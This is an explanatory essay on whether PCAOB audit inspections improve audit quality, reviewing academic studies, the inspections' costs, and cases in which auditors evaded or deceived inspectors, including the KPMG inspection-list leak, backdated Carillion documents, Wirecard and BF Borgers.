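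In October 2026 Demetrios Logothetis became the first head of the PCAOB to visit mainland China since the 2022 agreement took effect. During the four-day visit he watched inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the chairman of the securities regulator and a vice minister of finance in Beijing. Inspections were taking place on the mainland as well as in Hong Kong. The American side said that it would not lower its standards in China and that cooperation depended on continued full access, according to Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026). Washington has stepped up its scrutiny of the agreement, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026).

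## Whether inspection makes audits better

Inspection could improve audits in three ways. Inspectors can catch a bad audit, after which the auditor does the missing work and the company corrects any error in its accounts. They can teach the firm something that improves its later audits, including those that are never inspected. And auditors may be more careful because they know that inspectors might choose their audit. Catching bad audits probably accounts for the least improvement.

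### How many bad audits inspectors can catch

Suppose inspectors pick a share *s* of all audits at random, and spot the problem in a deficient one with probability *d*. The share of all deficient audits that they catch is

*s* × *d*

Inspectors who read 10 percent of audits and spot 80 percent of the problems in the audits they read catch 8 percent of deficient audits. They read a smaller share at the largest American firms. In 2025 they read about 3 percent of Deloitte's issuer audits, so at the same 80 percent rate they would catch about 2.4 percent of the deficient ones. The 80 percent figure may be too high, since inspectors read only parts of each audit.

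Choosing audits by risk helps. Let *r* be the deficiency rate among the inspected audits divided by the rate among all audits. The share caught is then

*s* × *d* × *r*

In the earlier example, a firm has 1,000 audits, and 30 percent of the 100 risky ones are deficient, compared with 7.5 percent of all its audits. If inspectors read exactly the 100 risky ones, *r* is 4, and they catch 24 of the 75 deficient audits, or 32 percent.

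Real inspectors can't sort audits that well. The PCAOB's risk-based picks were hardly worse than its random ones in 2023 and about twice as likely to be deficient in 2024, so *r* was about 1 and then about 2. If *r* is 2, inspectors who read 3 percent of a large firm's audits will catch about 5 percent of the deficient ones. (They also favor companies where an error would hurt many investors, so what they catch may matter more than the count suggests.)

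Inspectors review an audit only after the auditor has signed the report, and American inspections have led to only about three to five restatements for every 100 deficient audits. If inspection does much good, most of the benefit must come in audits that inspectors don't review.

### What firms learn from a finding

An inspection finding can lead auditors to errors in other audits, as happened after the PCAOB's 2004 inspections. Inspectors found that five of Deloitte's clients had misclassified some current liabilities (debts due within a year). Deloitte then searched its other audits and found the same mistake in three more, according to *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015). The board also raised the matter with other audit firms, and more companies restated their accounts.

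The profession and its regulator both think firms learn this way on a large scale. In August 2026 the Center for Audit Quality took the falling deficiency rates as a sign that firms were fixing problems from earlier inspections. A year earlier, the PCAOB's acting chair, George Botic, said the firms' efforts were "positively impacting audit quality" (Bloomberg Law, *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator*, 2025).

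Deficiency rates are poor evidence of whether inspection improves audits, because the inspectors themselves produce them. The rates have also risen and fallen for two decades while inspectors changed what they looked for, so they can't show whether firms were learning. A better test uses evidence from outside the inspection reports.

*The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* (Aobdia, 2018) examines what auditors did after a finding. Aobdia, who spent two years at the board as a research fellow, used its confidential inspection data for 2003 to 2013 and the hours that the eight largest firms worked on each audit from 2008 to 2013. After a finding, the firm put 9 percent more hours into that client's next audit, compared with uninspected audits, and partners put in 20 percent more. Two years later, these clients were restating their financial statements less often.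 These figures come from *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly* (2018), an article in Kellogg Insight, a publication of Northwestern University's business school.

Auditors also worked longer on uninspected audits if the same partner or office had received a finding on another audit. The quality of clients' accounts improved most when the board had criticized the firm's quality control system as well as the individual audit.

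Some of the improvement could be regression to the mean. If an inspector catches a team in a bad year, the team's next audit will probably be better anyway. Comparing it with uninspected audits doesn't fully remove this problem, because the audits that inspectors fault are more likely to come from bad years. The extra hours on other audits are more convincing evidence, since nobody had singled those audits out for being bad.

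Lennox and Pittman had found that clients paid little attention to PCAOB reports, and Lennox went on to ask whether auditors do. By 2009 auditors were giving fewer and fewer adverse opinions on companies' internal controls, and the SEC suspected that they were missing weaknesses. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on internal control audits. DeFond and Lennox examined the opinions for fiscal years 2010 to 2013 in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2015). They compared each audit firm with its own record at other times and allowed for changes common to all firms in a given year.

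Firms that drew more criticism of their internal control audits later gave more adverse opinions. A firm at the 90th percentile for criticism had a 5.2 percent chance of giving a client an adverse opinion, compared with 2.0 percent for a firm at the 10th percentile.

DeFond and Lennox offer some evidence that auditors who gave more adverse opinions had become better at finding weaknesses, not just more cautious. After critical inspection reports, auditors became more likely to give adverse opinions to companies that were misstating their accounts at the time, which almost certainly had weak controls. Audit firms that gave more adverse opinions didn't get better inspection reports, so they had little to gain from giving such opinions freely. Audit fees also rose at the annually inspected firms, as one would expect if auditors were doing more work.

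This is good evidence that auditors respond to specific criticism. But it concerns the subject inspectors were pressing hardest, so it can't show whether audits of other areas, such as inventory, got better or worse in the same years.

### Clients the inspectors could not choose

When the PCAOB inspects a foreign audit firm, it can't review the firm's audits of companies that have nothing to do with American markets. *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* (Shroff, 2015), a draft of a later paper, compared those companies with similar ones in the same countries whose auditors had no SEC-registered clients and so faced no PCAOB inspection.

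After the inspections, the first group's accruals became more reliable by two standard measures. Accruals are the parts of a company's profit that it has recorded but not yet received or paid in cash, so they depend heavily on estimates. The threat of inspection can't easily explain this improvement, because PCAOB inspectors could not have chosen these audits. The auditors seem instead to have applied what they had learned to all their clients.

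Accruals are a weak guide to the quality of an audit. Aobdia compared public measures with inspectors' verdicts and found that one of the two kinds of measure Shroff used had no relation to inspection findings. A large change in the other kind (one standard deviation) went with only a 2-point rise in the chance of a finding. Accruals might therefore improve while most of the problems inspectors complain about remain.

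### What happens after a clean inspection

Auditors can also learn the wrong lesson from an inspection. Aobdia found that when an inspected audit passed, the quality of that client's accounts fell the following year, and the auditors' hours fell the year after that.

A firm that passes an inspection learns that it did at least enough work, and perhaps more than it needed to. Inspectors are also less likely to return to the same client the next year. A firm that wants the most profitable audit would like to be "exactly at the standard", as Aobdia put it to Kellogg Insight. Firms that specialized in the client's industry did not cut back, possibly because their clients expect better than the minimum.

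Seventy-two percent of the inspected audits passed. If hours rise 9 percent on the other 28 percent, a drop of only 3.5 percent on those that passed cancels the gain, assuming the audits are of similar size. Whether inspection adds work overall may therefore depend on the audits that inspectors don't read. Aobdia thinks the net effect is good, partly because inspectors read so few audits that effort can fall after a pass on only a few. Aobdia also suggests more random inspections, so that auditors can't predict which audits will be inspected.

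The timing doesn't quite fit this explanation. If auditors did worse work because they spent less time on it, their hours should have fallen first or at the same time, but the quality of the accounts fell a year before the hours did. Perhaps auditors became less demanding before they started spending less time on audits. Or some of the decline may have been chance, with unusually good audits followed by ordinary ones.

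### The threat of being chosen

Suppose an auditor can save an amount *c* by skimping on an audit and will lose an amount *L* if inspectors find out. For someone who cares only about money, skimping pays when

*c* > *s* × *d* × *L*

If inspectors read 3 percent of audits and spot 80 percent of the problems, the loss must be about 42 times the saving to deter this auditor. At a small firm where inspectors read every issuer audit once every three years, a loss of about four times the saving is enough.

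The board's fines are unlikely to cause losses that large very often. Gipper and colleagues counted only 56 separate violations that led to sanctions from 2003 to 2012. But auditors told Johnson, Keune and Winchel, in interviews cited by DeFond and Lennox, that a bad inspection result hurts their pay and their chances of promotion. According to Aobdia, a finding at one of the larger firms also makes the client more likely to change auditors. A partner with a career at stake may worry about a 3 percent chance of inspection even if the firm as a whole could ignore it.

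Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, came close to directly testing the effect of the threat of inspection. Several governments kept the PCAOB's inspectors out for years, so some foreign auditors of American-listed companies could expect an inspection and others could not. Auditors who could expect one gave more going concern opinions (warnings that a company may not survive another year) and reported more material weaknesses. Their clients also showed fewer signs of earnings management (using accounting choices to push reported profit toward a desired figure). The two groups of auditors did not observably differ before the inspections started.

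This is a strong design because all of these companies sold securities in the United States and had to follow American rules. It also avoids much of the regression problem, since it compares auditors by where they work rather than by how their last inspection went. The effect appeared in countries with and without their own audit regulator. However, some of the auditors open to inspection had been inspected, so part of the difference could come from what they learned in those inspections. Governments that refuse foreign inspectors may also differ from others in ways that changed after inspections began.

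Lamoreaux treats going concern opinions as a sign of a better audit, but in Aobdia's data they were associated with more inspection findings. Both can be true if strict firms issue more of these warnings and then do less work on the companies they have warned about. Still, Lamoreaux's result would be less persuasive if it rested on those opinions alone.

Audits also seem to be better at firms that are inspected more often. In *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection*, Tanyi and Litt (2017) compared non-Big Four firms large enough for annual inspection with firms on the three-year cycle. From 2000 to 2003, the two groups' clients were about equally likely to misstate their accounts and paid similar fees. From 2004 to 2011, clients of the annually inspected firms were less likely to misstate their accounts or to narrowly meet analysts' profit forecasts, and they paid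 higher fees. Clients' accounts also improved when a firm moved from the three-year cycle to annual inspection.

Abbott, Buslepp and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Association between PCAOB Inspection Reports and Seasoned Equity Offering Discounting* that inspectors read a much smaller percentage of the audits at annually inspected firms, so any one audit there is often less likely to be chosen. Deterrence alone would therefore not lead these firms to do better. If they did better anyway, the yearly feedback may have mattered more than the chance of an audit being chosen. Part of the difference also came from which clients the firms accepted. Tanyi and Litt found that the annually inspected firms had become more likely to drop risky clients and take on safer ones. Their clients' accounts would have improved even if the audits had stayed the same, and the risky companies still had to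 find an auditor elsewhere.

### Separating inspection from the rest of the 2002 law

The PCAOB's inspections began while Congress and the SEC were changing much else, so a simple comparison of American audits before and after 2003 proves little. Gipper and colleagues tried to isolate the new oversight by looking at how strongly share prices respond to earnings news. If investors trust the accounts more, the same surprise in reported profit should move the price further. In its simplest form the relation is

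price change = *a* + *b* × earnings surprise

The surprise is the difference between a company's reported profit and analysts' forecasts, and the price change is measured against the market over three days. The number *b* is the earnings response coefficient. The paper compared the change in *b* at 4,289 American companies with the change at 579 foreign companies that also traded in the United States but whose auditors the PCAOB had not yet inspected. Subtracting the second change from the first removes whatever affected both groups alike.

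The table shows which of the big changes that subtraction removes.

| When | What changed for American companies | Did it also apply to the foreign companies? |
|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | Executives had to certify the accounts | Yes |
| April 2003 | New rules required independent audit committees | Yes |
| June 2003 | The PCAOB began limited inspections of the Big Four | No |
| 2004 | The PCAOB began full inspections | No |
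| November 2004 | Auditors of larger companies had to give an opinion on internal controls | Not until 2006 or 2007 |

A 1 percent earnings surprise at the American companies moved the share price by 3.7 percent before the inspections and by about 4.4 percent afterwards, an increase of almost a fifth relative to the foreign companies. The effect was weak after the limited inspections of 2003 and clear after the full ones.

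Audits of internal controls don't seem to explain the increase. They are the main rival explanation because the foreign companies got them later, but the increase was at least as large among smaller American companies, which were exempt. The increase also doesn't seem to come from companies repairing their reputations after Enron, because it was no larger among Arthur Andersen's former clients, who had the most reason to do so.

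Gipper and colleagues ran a separate test that left out the foreign companies. The board took three years to inspect all the small American audit firms, so the test could compare clients of firms already inspected with clients of firms not yet inspected. Price responses rose after inspection in this test too, and the inspections rarely coincided with the other reforms.

The strength of the result depends on how the paper treated extreme earnings surprises. In some versions that allowed for fixed differences between companies, the effect shrank or lost statistical significance until the sample covered more years. The result also measures what investors believed, and a new regulator with an impressive name could have reassured them even if its inspections did nothing. Lamoreaux's and Aobdia's results make that less likely, but share prices alone can't rule it out.

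This design also can't separate the effect of inspections from the effect of the penalties that came with them. The dates help a little, because the PCAOB didn't bring its first enforcement case against a Big Four firm until December 2007, after most of the rise in investors' responses. Most of that rise therefore didn't depend on auditors and investors seeing a large firm punished, though they knew from the start that the board could punish one.

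A recent drop in enforcement may eventually provide another test. The board brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and total penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). If the fear of punishment keeps auditors careful, audits done in 2026 and later should get worse. The low deficiency rates of 2025 don't contradict this, because they mostly concern audits of 2024 accounts. The test may be weak, because the 2025 total was still above the average for 2020 to 2024, according to JD Supra's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*.

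### Whether a good report pays

Auditors would have another reason to do careful work if a good inspection report helped their clients raise money. The evidence that it does comes mostly from smaller audit firms and foreign ones.

Abbott and colleagues studied publicly traded companies that were selling new shares, usually at a discount to the previous day's price. Among 864 such sales by clients of small audit firms inspected every three years, the discount was 1.7 percentage points larger if the PCAOB had found the auditor deficient. On a $50 million sale, that is $850,000. The 2,776 sales by clients of large firms showed no such pattern. Weak companies may end up with weak auditors, so investors may be reacting to the company rather than to the inspection finding.

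*Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2019) found that foreign companies raised additional outside capital worth 1.4 percent of their assets, and increased investment by 0.5 percent of assets, after their auditor received an inspection report that listed no deficiencies.

Large American firms may be different because nobody can tell which company's audit failed. *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality*, a PCAOB working paper by Acito, Amel-Zadeh and colleagues, examines audit firms with so few public clients that readers can guess which company an inspection report describes. Those companies' shares rose after good inspection results and fell after bad ones. When readers couldn't connect a result to a company, prices didn't move. By withholding companies' names, the board gives up most of the pressure investors could apply.

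### What inspection costs

Recent budget cuts reduced the compulsory fee that funds the board by 18.4 percent to $306 million, according to Canadian Accountant, so it had been about $375 million. Inspections take about 45 percent of the board's budget. At the earlier fee, that suggests they cost roughly $170 million a year, or about $190,000 for each of the roughly 880 audits inspectors reviewed in 2025.

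Inspections would be very expensive if their only benefit were catching misstatements. Inspecting about 780 public company audits, with a deficiency rate of 23 percent and three to five restatements per 100 deficient audits, would produce about five to nine restatements a year, at roughly $20 million to $35 million each. This figure is crude because the money also pays for other things, including reviews of firms' quality controls. But it again shows that the value of inspections depends heavily on their effect on audits that inspectors don't read.

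Higher audit fees are probably a larger cost. Some of the increase pays for the extra work that inspection is supposed to produce, and that money isn't wasted if the accounts become more reliable. Fees rose for clients of both large and small firms once inspections began, but companies also started paying for audits of their internal controls in the same period. Tanyi and Litt acknowledge that the two effects are hard to separate. Gipper and colleagues don't claim that the benefits they found exceed the costs.

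Some small audit firms gave up their public clients. A 2011 study by DeFond and Lennox found that the firms that left tended to be the worse auditors, so their exit would raise average quality even if no remaining firm audited better. Shroff cites these exits as an effect of inspections, but DeFond and Lennox's 2017 paper attributes them to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a whole. The exits left the small companies that had employed these firms with fewer auditors to choose from.

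Inspection can also lead auditors to shift effort toward the audits they expect to be inspected. Aobdia and Petacchi report in *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?* that partners at the largest firms can predict which of their audits the firm's internal inspectors will pick, and that they move effort to those audits. Partners seem less able to predict the PCAOB's choices. In Houston and Stefaniak's survey of 107 partners, which Aobdia cites, partners said they couldn't tell which of their audits the board would choose, or when.

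Auditors can still guess which parts of an audit the board will read, since inspectors look at revenue so often. The board's occasional checks of routine areas are a partial safeguard. At the Big Four in 2024, inspectors found deficiencies in routine areas about as often as in revenue. That doesn't suggest gross neglect, although routine areas ought to be easier to get right.

### What auditors say about it

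In three interview studies that DeFond and Lennox cite, auditors said that most findings reflect differences in professional judgment, and that inspectors lack the incentives and technical expertise to find the problems worth fixing. Some auditors told Johnson, Keune and Winchel that clients took little interest in the reports, and that fixing deficiencies was expensive if clients wouldn't pay for it. The PCAOB says it bases findings on missing evidence and doesn't challenge reasonable judgments.

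Auditors rate inspections more favorably in surveys than in interviews. The partners whom Houston and Stefaniak surveyed agreed that inspections were very detailed within the areas covered. In another survey that Aobdia cites, small firms agreed that inspectors had adequate technical knowledge and behaved professionally. Auditors may be more candid in an interview than on a questionnaire, but those with a grievance may also be more likely to agree to a long interview about their regulator.

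What auditors do after a finding is better evidence than what they say about it. Partners put in 20 percent more hours after a finding, and two years later the same clients were restating less often. The extra hours suggest that the findings weren't mostly about missing paperwork, which junior staff could fix. Partners whose pay depends on the next inspection might work those hours just to satisfy the inspectors, even if the criticism was unfair, but that wouldn't explain the drop in restatements.

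Aobdia could identify these clients only because the PCAOB shared its confidential records. The board approves its research fellows' topics and their use of nonpublic data, though Kellogg Insight reports that the board could not have stopped Aobdia from publishing an unwelcome result. Gipper was also a research fellow at the board, and Leuz was an economic adviser. Nothing suggests that these ties changed the findings, but outsiders would need the board's permission to see the data and repeat Aobdia's work.

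## What inspectors miss, and how auditors have misled them

Inspectors miss most bad audits because they never open the files, but they also miss some whose files they do open. The audit team may have known that inspectors were coming, someone may have improved or invented part of the file, or the client may have fooled both the auditor and the inspector. In one case, inspectors saw that a firm's audits were bad, but the firm kept signing opinions.

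In its *2025 inspections procedures*, the PCAOB tells readers not to take an inspection report as assurance that the firm's audits, or its clients' accounts, have no problems beyond those it describes.

### Preparing the audit that will be checked

A partner who can guess which audit will be checked has a reason to work harder on it. Aobdia and Petacchi (2023) tested this in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, using confidential PCAOB data on the internal inspection programmes of large audit firms. The results therefore concern the firms' own inspections, not the PCAOB's.

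Partners could often predict when the internal inspectors would come and which audits they would choose. Teams put extra effort into those audits, which made a good rating more likely. Effort on the client fell back to its old level after a good rating, but after a bad one the team worked harder on that client's later audits.

In an earlier draft, Aobdia and Petacchi write that the second partner who must approve the audit report also shifted effort towards the audit that the inspectors would choose. That partner is supposed to act as a separate check on every audit.

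The evidence that the extra effort improved the audits is weaker, because the result changed between drafts. In Aobdia and Petacchi's first draft, the effort brought no change in audit fees or in the quality of clients' accounts, which suggested that it was mostly wasted. In a later version, *Audit Firm Internal Governance, Auditor Behavior, and Financial Reporting Quality*, which Aobdia presented, accounts improved only if the PCAOB considered the firm's internal programme effective. At other firms, the added hours probably went into excessive documentation. The published paper reports some improvement in the year of the inspection. Every version found that partners can predict internal inspections, though the wording softened from "highly predictable" to "often predictable".

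In an invented example, a partner has ten audits, each with a 30 percent chance of being deficient, and knows which one inspectors will read. Moving some hours to that audit lowers its risk to 10 percent and raises the risk on each of the other nine to 32 percent. The average risk barely changes, from 30 to 29.8 percent, but inspectors who read only audits prepared this way will report a deficiency rate of 10 percent.

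This problem can affect the PCAOB's inspections even if nobody can predict which audits it will choose. Its inspectors consider the results of a firm's internal reviews when they decide which audits are risky, so a partner who prepared well for an internal review may also look like a low risk to the board.

Partners in Houston and Stefaniak's survey said they could not predict which audits the PCAOB would choose. *Investigating the effects of post-audit review salience on auditor judgments*, a University of Alabama study, is less reassuring. It found that 63 percent of partners can anticipate, or try to anticipate, which audits their firm's internal reviewers will choose, and 62 percent can or try to anticipate the PCAOB's choices. The two results are compatible, since many of those who try may guess badly. But partners seem about as interested in guessing the board's choices as their own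 firm's.

Even auditors who can't guess which audits inspectors will choose may guess which accounts they will examine. The American Accounting Association's *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* summarizes an experiment with 182 experienced auditors. The auditors planned more hours for accounts they thought inspectors were likely to examine, although those accounts had no higher risk of misstatement, and took hours away from other accounts. The audit was imaginary, but on a real audit with a fixed budget, adding hours to some accounts would also mean cutting them elsewhere.

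An inspector can't see any of this in a single file, which will look like good work. Comparing hours across audits might reveal it. If a team spent far more time on the inspected audit than on the same client a year earlier, and less on the partner's other clients, the inspector would have reason to open one of those other clients' files. The board can evidently get data on hours, because its research fellows have used them.

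Random selection makes guessing harder, but it is no help if somebody gives the firm the list.

### KPMG gets the list

From 2015 to 2017, senior people at KPMG's American firm obtained confidential PCAOB information about which of the firm's audits the board planned to inspect. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a settlement order whose facts KPMG admitted.

In its 2013 inspection of KPMG, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 audits it inspected, or 46 percent, up from 34 percent the year before, and the SEC's chief accountant's office was highly critical. As part of its efforts to improve, KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected the firm. Before leaving the board in April 2015, Sweet copied its list of the KPMG audits it would inspect that year, the areas it would examine in each, and its criteria for choosing audits.

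On Sweet's first day at KPMG, colleagues asked over lunch about the coming inspections. Sweet later testified that David Middendorf, who oversaw audit quality at the firm's national office, told Sweet the next day to "remember where [your] paycheck came from". Sweet handed over the list within days.

The list came too late for anyone to change much, because KPMG had already locked the files of all but two of the audits. The SEC found no sign that anyone altered them. The list was still useful, because Sweet could tell some partners why the board had picked their audits. KPMG's training materials stressed giving inspectors the "best first answer", and its national office believed that good answers significantly affected whether inspectors found a deficiency. Sweet also passed the selection criteria to an outside consultant KPMG had hired to predict the 2016 inspections.

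The next list reached KPMG while it could still complete its files. On 28 March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspections leader who had just missed a promotion, phoned Cynthia Holder, a former colleague who had moved to KPMG, and read out the names of 13 clients. KPMG had already signed its opinions on all of them, but auditors then had 45 days to assemble the final file. The rules allowed them to finish the paperwork in that time, though they should have finished the audit itself before signing.

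Seven of the 13 were banks in a KPMG programme that monitored how teams audited the allowance for loan losses. KPMG had promoted this programme as proof that it was serious about improving, and SEC officials had criticized the firm again only weeks earlier. National office staff reviewed the seven files and proposed revisions, and the audit teams decided which to adopt. To hide what was going on, a partner told the teams that the office was gathering information on all 35 banks in the programme.

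The inspectors then had no comments on how KPMG had audited the general allowance for loan losses, an area where they had criticized it for years. They named two of the audits they reviewed "positive quality events", meaning the board wanted to find out what had made them so good.

After the board learned of the leak, it inspected ten other bank audits as replacements. Six had deficiencies in the work on the allowance. Suppose the seven reviewed audits and the ten replacements had really been equally good. The chance that all six deficient audits would fall among the ten replacements is then

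C(10, 6) / C(17, 6) = 210 / 12,376

or 1.7 percent. The comparison isn't perfect, because the monitoring programme might have made the seven audits better in honest ways. Still, a few weeks of late editing seems to have made a great difference to what the inspectors saw.

A leak also removes the threat of inspection, because a firm with a complete list knows that it can skimp safely on everything else.

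To inspectors, changes made within the 45 days would have looked like normal assembly of the file. The edit history might have shown a burst of activity after 28 March, but it would have looked suspicious only if they compared it with the files of banks that weren't on the list. The sudden improvement was a better clue. One of the KPMG partners involved worried that if the leaks stopped, the deficiencies would return and be hard to explain. KPMG now locks its files within two business days of issuing the report.

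In early 2017 Wada passed on information again, this time including a list of 47 audits. These audits were still under way, so the teams could have done more of the missing work before signing. Middendorf called it "information that's too good not to use", according to the SEC. When Sweet warned one partner that her audit was on the list, the partner suspected the firm had obtained confidential information. Her concerns reached KPMG's management, which told the PCAOB.

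### How the penalties held up

In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million and to have an independent consultant review its ethics and integrity controls, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019).

The penalty also covered cheating on internal training exams, in which auditors at every level had shared answers. Some had changed a number in the exam's web link to lower the pass mark, and a few of them passed with less than a quarter of their answers right. The courses included training that the SEC had ordered after an earlier audit failure. Anyone who checked only whether the staff had passed would have found nothing wrong.

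In 2022 the board censured KPMG's former head of audit and imposed a $100,000 fine for failing to supervise the people involved. The fine was the largest it had ever imposed on an individual in a settled case (PCAOB, 2022).

The criminal cases eventually failed, although Sweet, Holder and two KPMG partners had pleaded guilty. Middendorf and Wada went to trial, and in March 2019 a jury acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them of wire fraud. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, but both stayed on bail while they appealed.

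For the wire fraud convictions to stand, the stolen information had to count as "property". In December 2022 the same appeals court, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, ruled in a case about leaks from a federal health agency that a regulator's confidential plans for new rules were not property. Prosecutors then gave up on the KPMG case. In a July 2023 filing on the court's *Motion Information Statement*, they conceded that they had not proved the inspection lists were any different from such plans. The PCAOB had spent time and money making the lists, but they were valuable only for regulating.

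The court sent the case back for dismissal on 5 December 2023, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023). The guilty pleas were also thrown out. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reports that Holder's was among the last, in March 2024, after she had served eight months in prison. By then, none of the six still had a conviction.

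None of this disproves the leak, and KPMG's admissions were not part of the criminal case. But prosecutors will find it hard to use the wire fraud law against anyone else who leaks an inspection list.

### Documents written for the inspectors

KPMG's British firm misled inspectors more directly, by giving them false documents. The FRC reviewed KPMG's audit of Regenersis in 2015 and its audit of the contractor Carillion in 2017, according to Osborne Clarke's *FRC obtains significant sanctions against audit team members* (2022). In each case, members of the audit team created papers and let the inspectors believe the papers dated from the original audit.

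The FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022) reports an independent tribunal's findings about documents given to inspectors of the two audits. The Carillion inspectors received minutes of meetings held at the end of the audit and a paper on how the team had chosen which construction contracts to test. The Regenersis inspectors received a paper on goodwill. Both papers falsely stated that the auditors had done certain work.

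The minutes are a less clear case. The auditors who wrote them misled the inspectors about when and how they had done so, but the tribunal did not uphold a separate allegation about their content. Minutes written a year late might still describe a real meeting. The FRC also did not allege in this case that the audits were bad or the accounts wrong.

One of the people who created the minutes was a junior accountant who had volunteered to help with the inspection. A manager then told the junior to copy the meeting notes, according to City AM's *Junior KPMG auditor 'should have questioned' manager's instructions, tribunal says*. The tribunal decided that the junior had lacked integrity by following the instructions without question, but had not been dishonest, and gave only a severe reprimand. The partner in charge of the Carillion audit got a £250,000 fine and a ten-year exclusion from the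 accountants' professional body. Three others got fines of £30,000 to £45,000 and exclusions of seven or eight years.

Auditors sometimes misfile things, so it is fair for inspectors to ask them to look for a missing document. The deception exploited this practice, because a dishonest team can learn from the request exactly what to write.

An inspector could guard against this by asking for the version in the locked file. If it isn't there, the inspector could ask for the document's electronic history or an email from the time with the document attached. People can fake these too, but doing so takes more work and gives them more chances to make a mistake.

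At Carillion, however, the file was also unreliable. The FRC's *Sanctions against KPMG LLP, KPMG Audit plc and two former partners* (2023) announced the outcome of separate investigations into the audits. The fine of £21 million was the FRC's largest ever. The regulator listed several failings in the 2016 audit, including not ensuring that "the audit file was a reliable record", as quoted in The Construction Index's *Carillion auditor fined a record £21m*.

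In its full decisions, published in May 2024, the FRC said that the auditors finished some procedures more than six weeks after the date of the audit report but recorded them as if they had finished them before it (quoted in AB magazine's *Our broken audit system*). An inspector can't tell from a file with false dates what evidence the auditors had when they signed.

### Wirecard's missing cash

An auditor may also honestly file false documents from a client. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after it admitted that €1.9 billion of its cash, about a quarter of its total assets, probably didn't exist. The money was supposed to be in trust accounts at Asian banks. EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade.

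Cash should be easy to audit, because the auditor can ask the bank. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee, without getting confirmation directly from a Singapore bank that supposedly held much of Wirecard's cash. When EY finally contacted two banks in the Philippines, where the money had supposedly moved, they replied that the documents were false.

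If that report is right, the file lacked the bank's own reply, and an inspector who opened the section on cash could have noticed and asked for it. But inspectors prefer complicated areas such as revenue and goodwill, and a bank balance normally looks routine. A better forgery, such as a convincing reply from a false bank address, could have fooled even an inspector who did look.

Germany's audit regulator, APAS, opened preliminary inquiries into EY's work in late 2019, after press reports about Wirecard, and had reached no public conclusion when the company failed. The head of APAS traded in Wirecard shares during that time. APAS's task was to examine EY's work, not to look for the cash. In 2023 it concluded that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and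 other public-interest clients.

### BF Borgers and the cost of delay

BF Borgers was a small Colorado firm with very many listed clients. On 3 May 2024 the SEC permanently barred the firm and its owner from auditing public companies and imposed $14 million in penalties. The SEC found that the firm's bad audits and reviews had affected more than 1,500 company filings from January 2021 to June 2023. Staff had copied workpapers from earlier audits, changed the dates, and recorded planning meetings that never took place.

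The PCAOB's inspectors had already reported that the firm signed opinions without sufficient evidence. But the ban came 40 months after the start of the period that the SEC examined, and about ten months after its end. There were 1,500 filings in those 30 months, so each month of delay allowed about 50 more.

The inspection reports alone couldn't stop the firm from signing audits, and its clients may have largely ignored the published findings, perhaps because some just wanted a cheap audit.

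Inspections that catch bad audits can still miss fraud. A copied workpaper can look adequate by itself. An inspector would have to compare it with the previous year's file, or another client's, to notice that only the dates had changed.

### Relying on the auditor's own record

In all these cases the inspectors relied mainly on the auditors' own records, which they could question only the same auditors about. Those records could be incomplete, altered to look better, backdated or copied, or they could accurately reproduce a client's forgery.

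Inspection is still useful despite this serious limit. In 2023 inspectors faulted 46 percent of the audits they read, working almost entirely from such records. Most auditors who skip a test evidently leave the gap visible in the records. Faking the test well takes effort and usually help from colleagues, any of whom might reveal it.

There are fairly cheap remedies besides the shorter deadline for final files. The board could tell fewer people which audits it will inspect, and finalize the list only after the files are locked, so that a leak would be less useful. Comparing a file with the previous year's would expose crude copying.

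Forged client documents are harder to detect because the inspector has to look outside the audit file. Inspectors could, for example, ask a bank to confirm one balance in each audit. At the PCAOB's current rate of public company inspections, that would take only about 780 letters a year. But inspectors would then be rechecking the company's figures, which the inspection system leaves to auditors, and they would expose only lies about bank balances.

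### Who uncovered the cases

The misconduct came to light and regulators punished the firms, but inspectors deserve little of the credit.

| Case | Who uncovered it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| KPMG leak, United States | A KPMG partner who became suspicious | About 21 months after Sweet handed over the first list |
| Regenersis documents | KPMG's internal investigation | About four years after the inspection |
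| Carillion documents | KPMG's internal investigation | About a year after the inspection |
| Wirecard | Journalists, then a special audit by KPMG, then EY itself | At least three years of false accounts |
| BF Borgers | PCAOB inspectors found bad audits, and the SEC established the fraud | 40 months from the first affected filings to the ban |

The table omits the internal inspections that Aobdia and Petacchi studied, because shifting effort between audits breaks no obvious rule and there was no misconduct to uncover.

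Inspection may still have helped indirectly. KPMG's American managers had a regulator to report to, and a good reason to report before somebody else did. In Britain the tribunal cut KPMG's fine for the false documents by 28 percent, from £20 million to £14.4 million, because the firm had reported itself, cooperated and admitted fault. That discount gives other firms some reason to come forward. The tribunal also called KPMG's response "impressive", according to the FRC's *Disciplinary Tribunal Report following sanctions against KPMG LLP and others* (2022).

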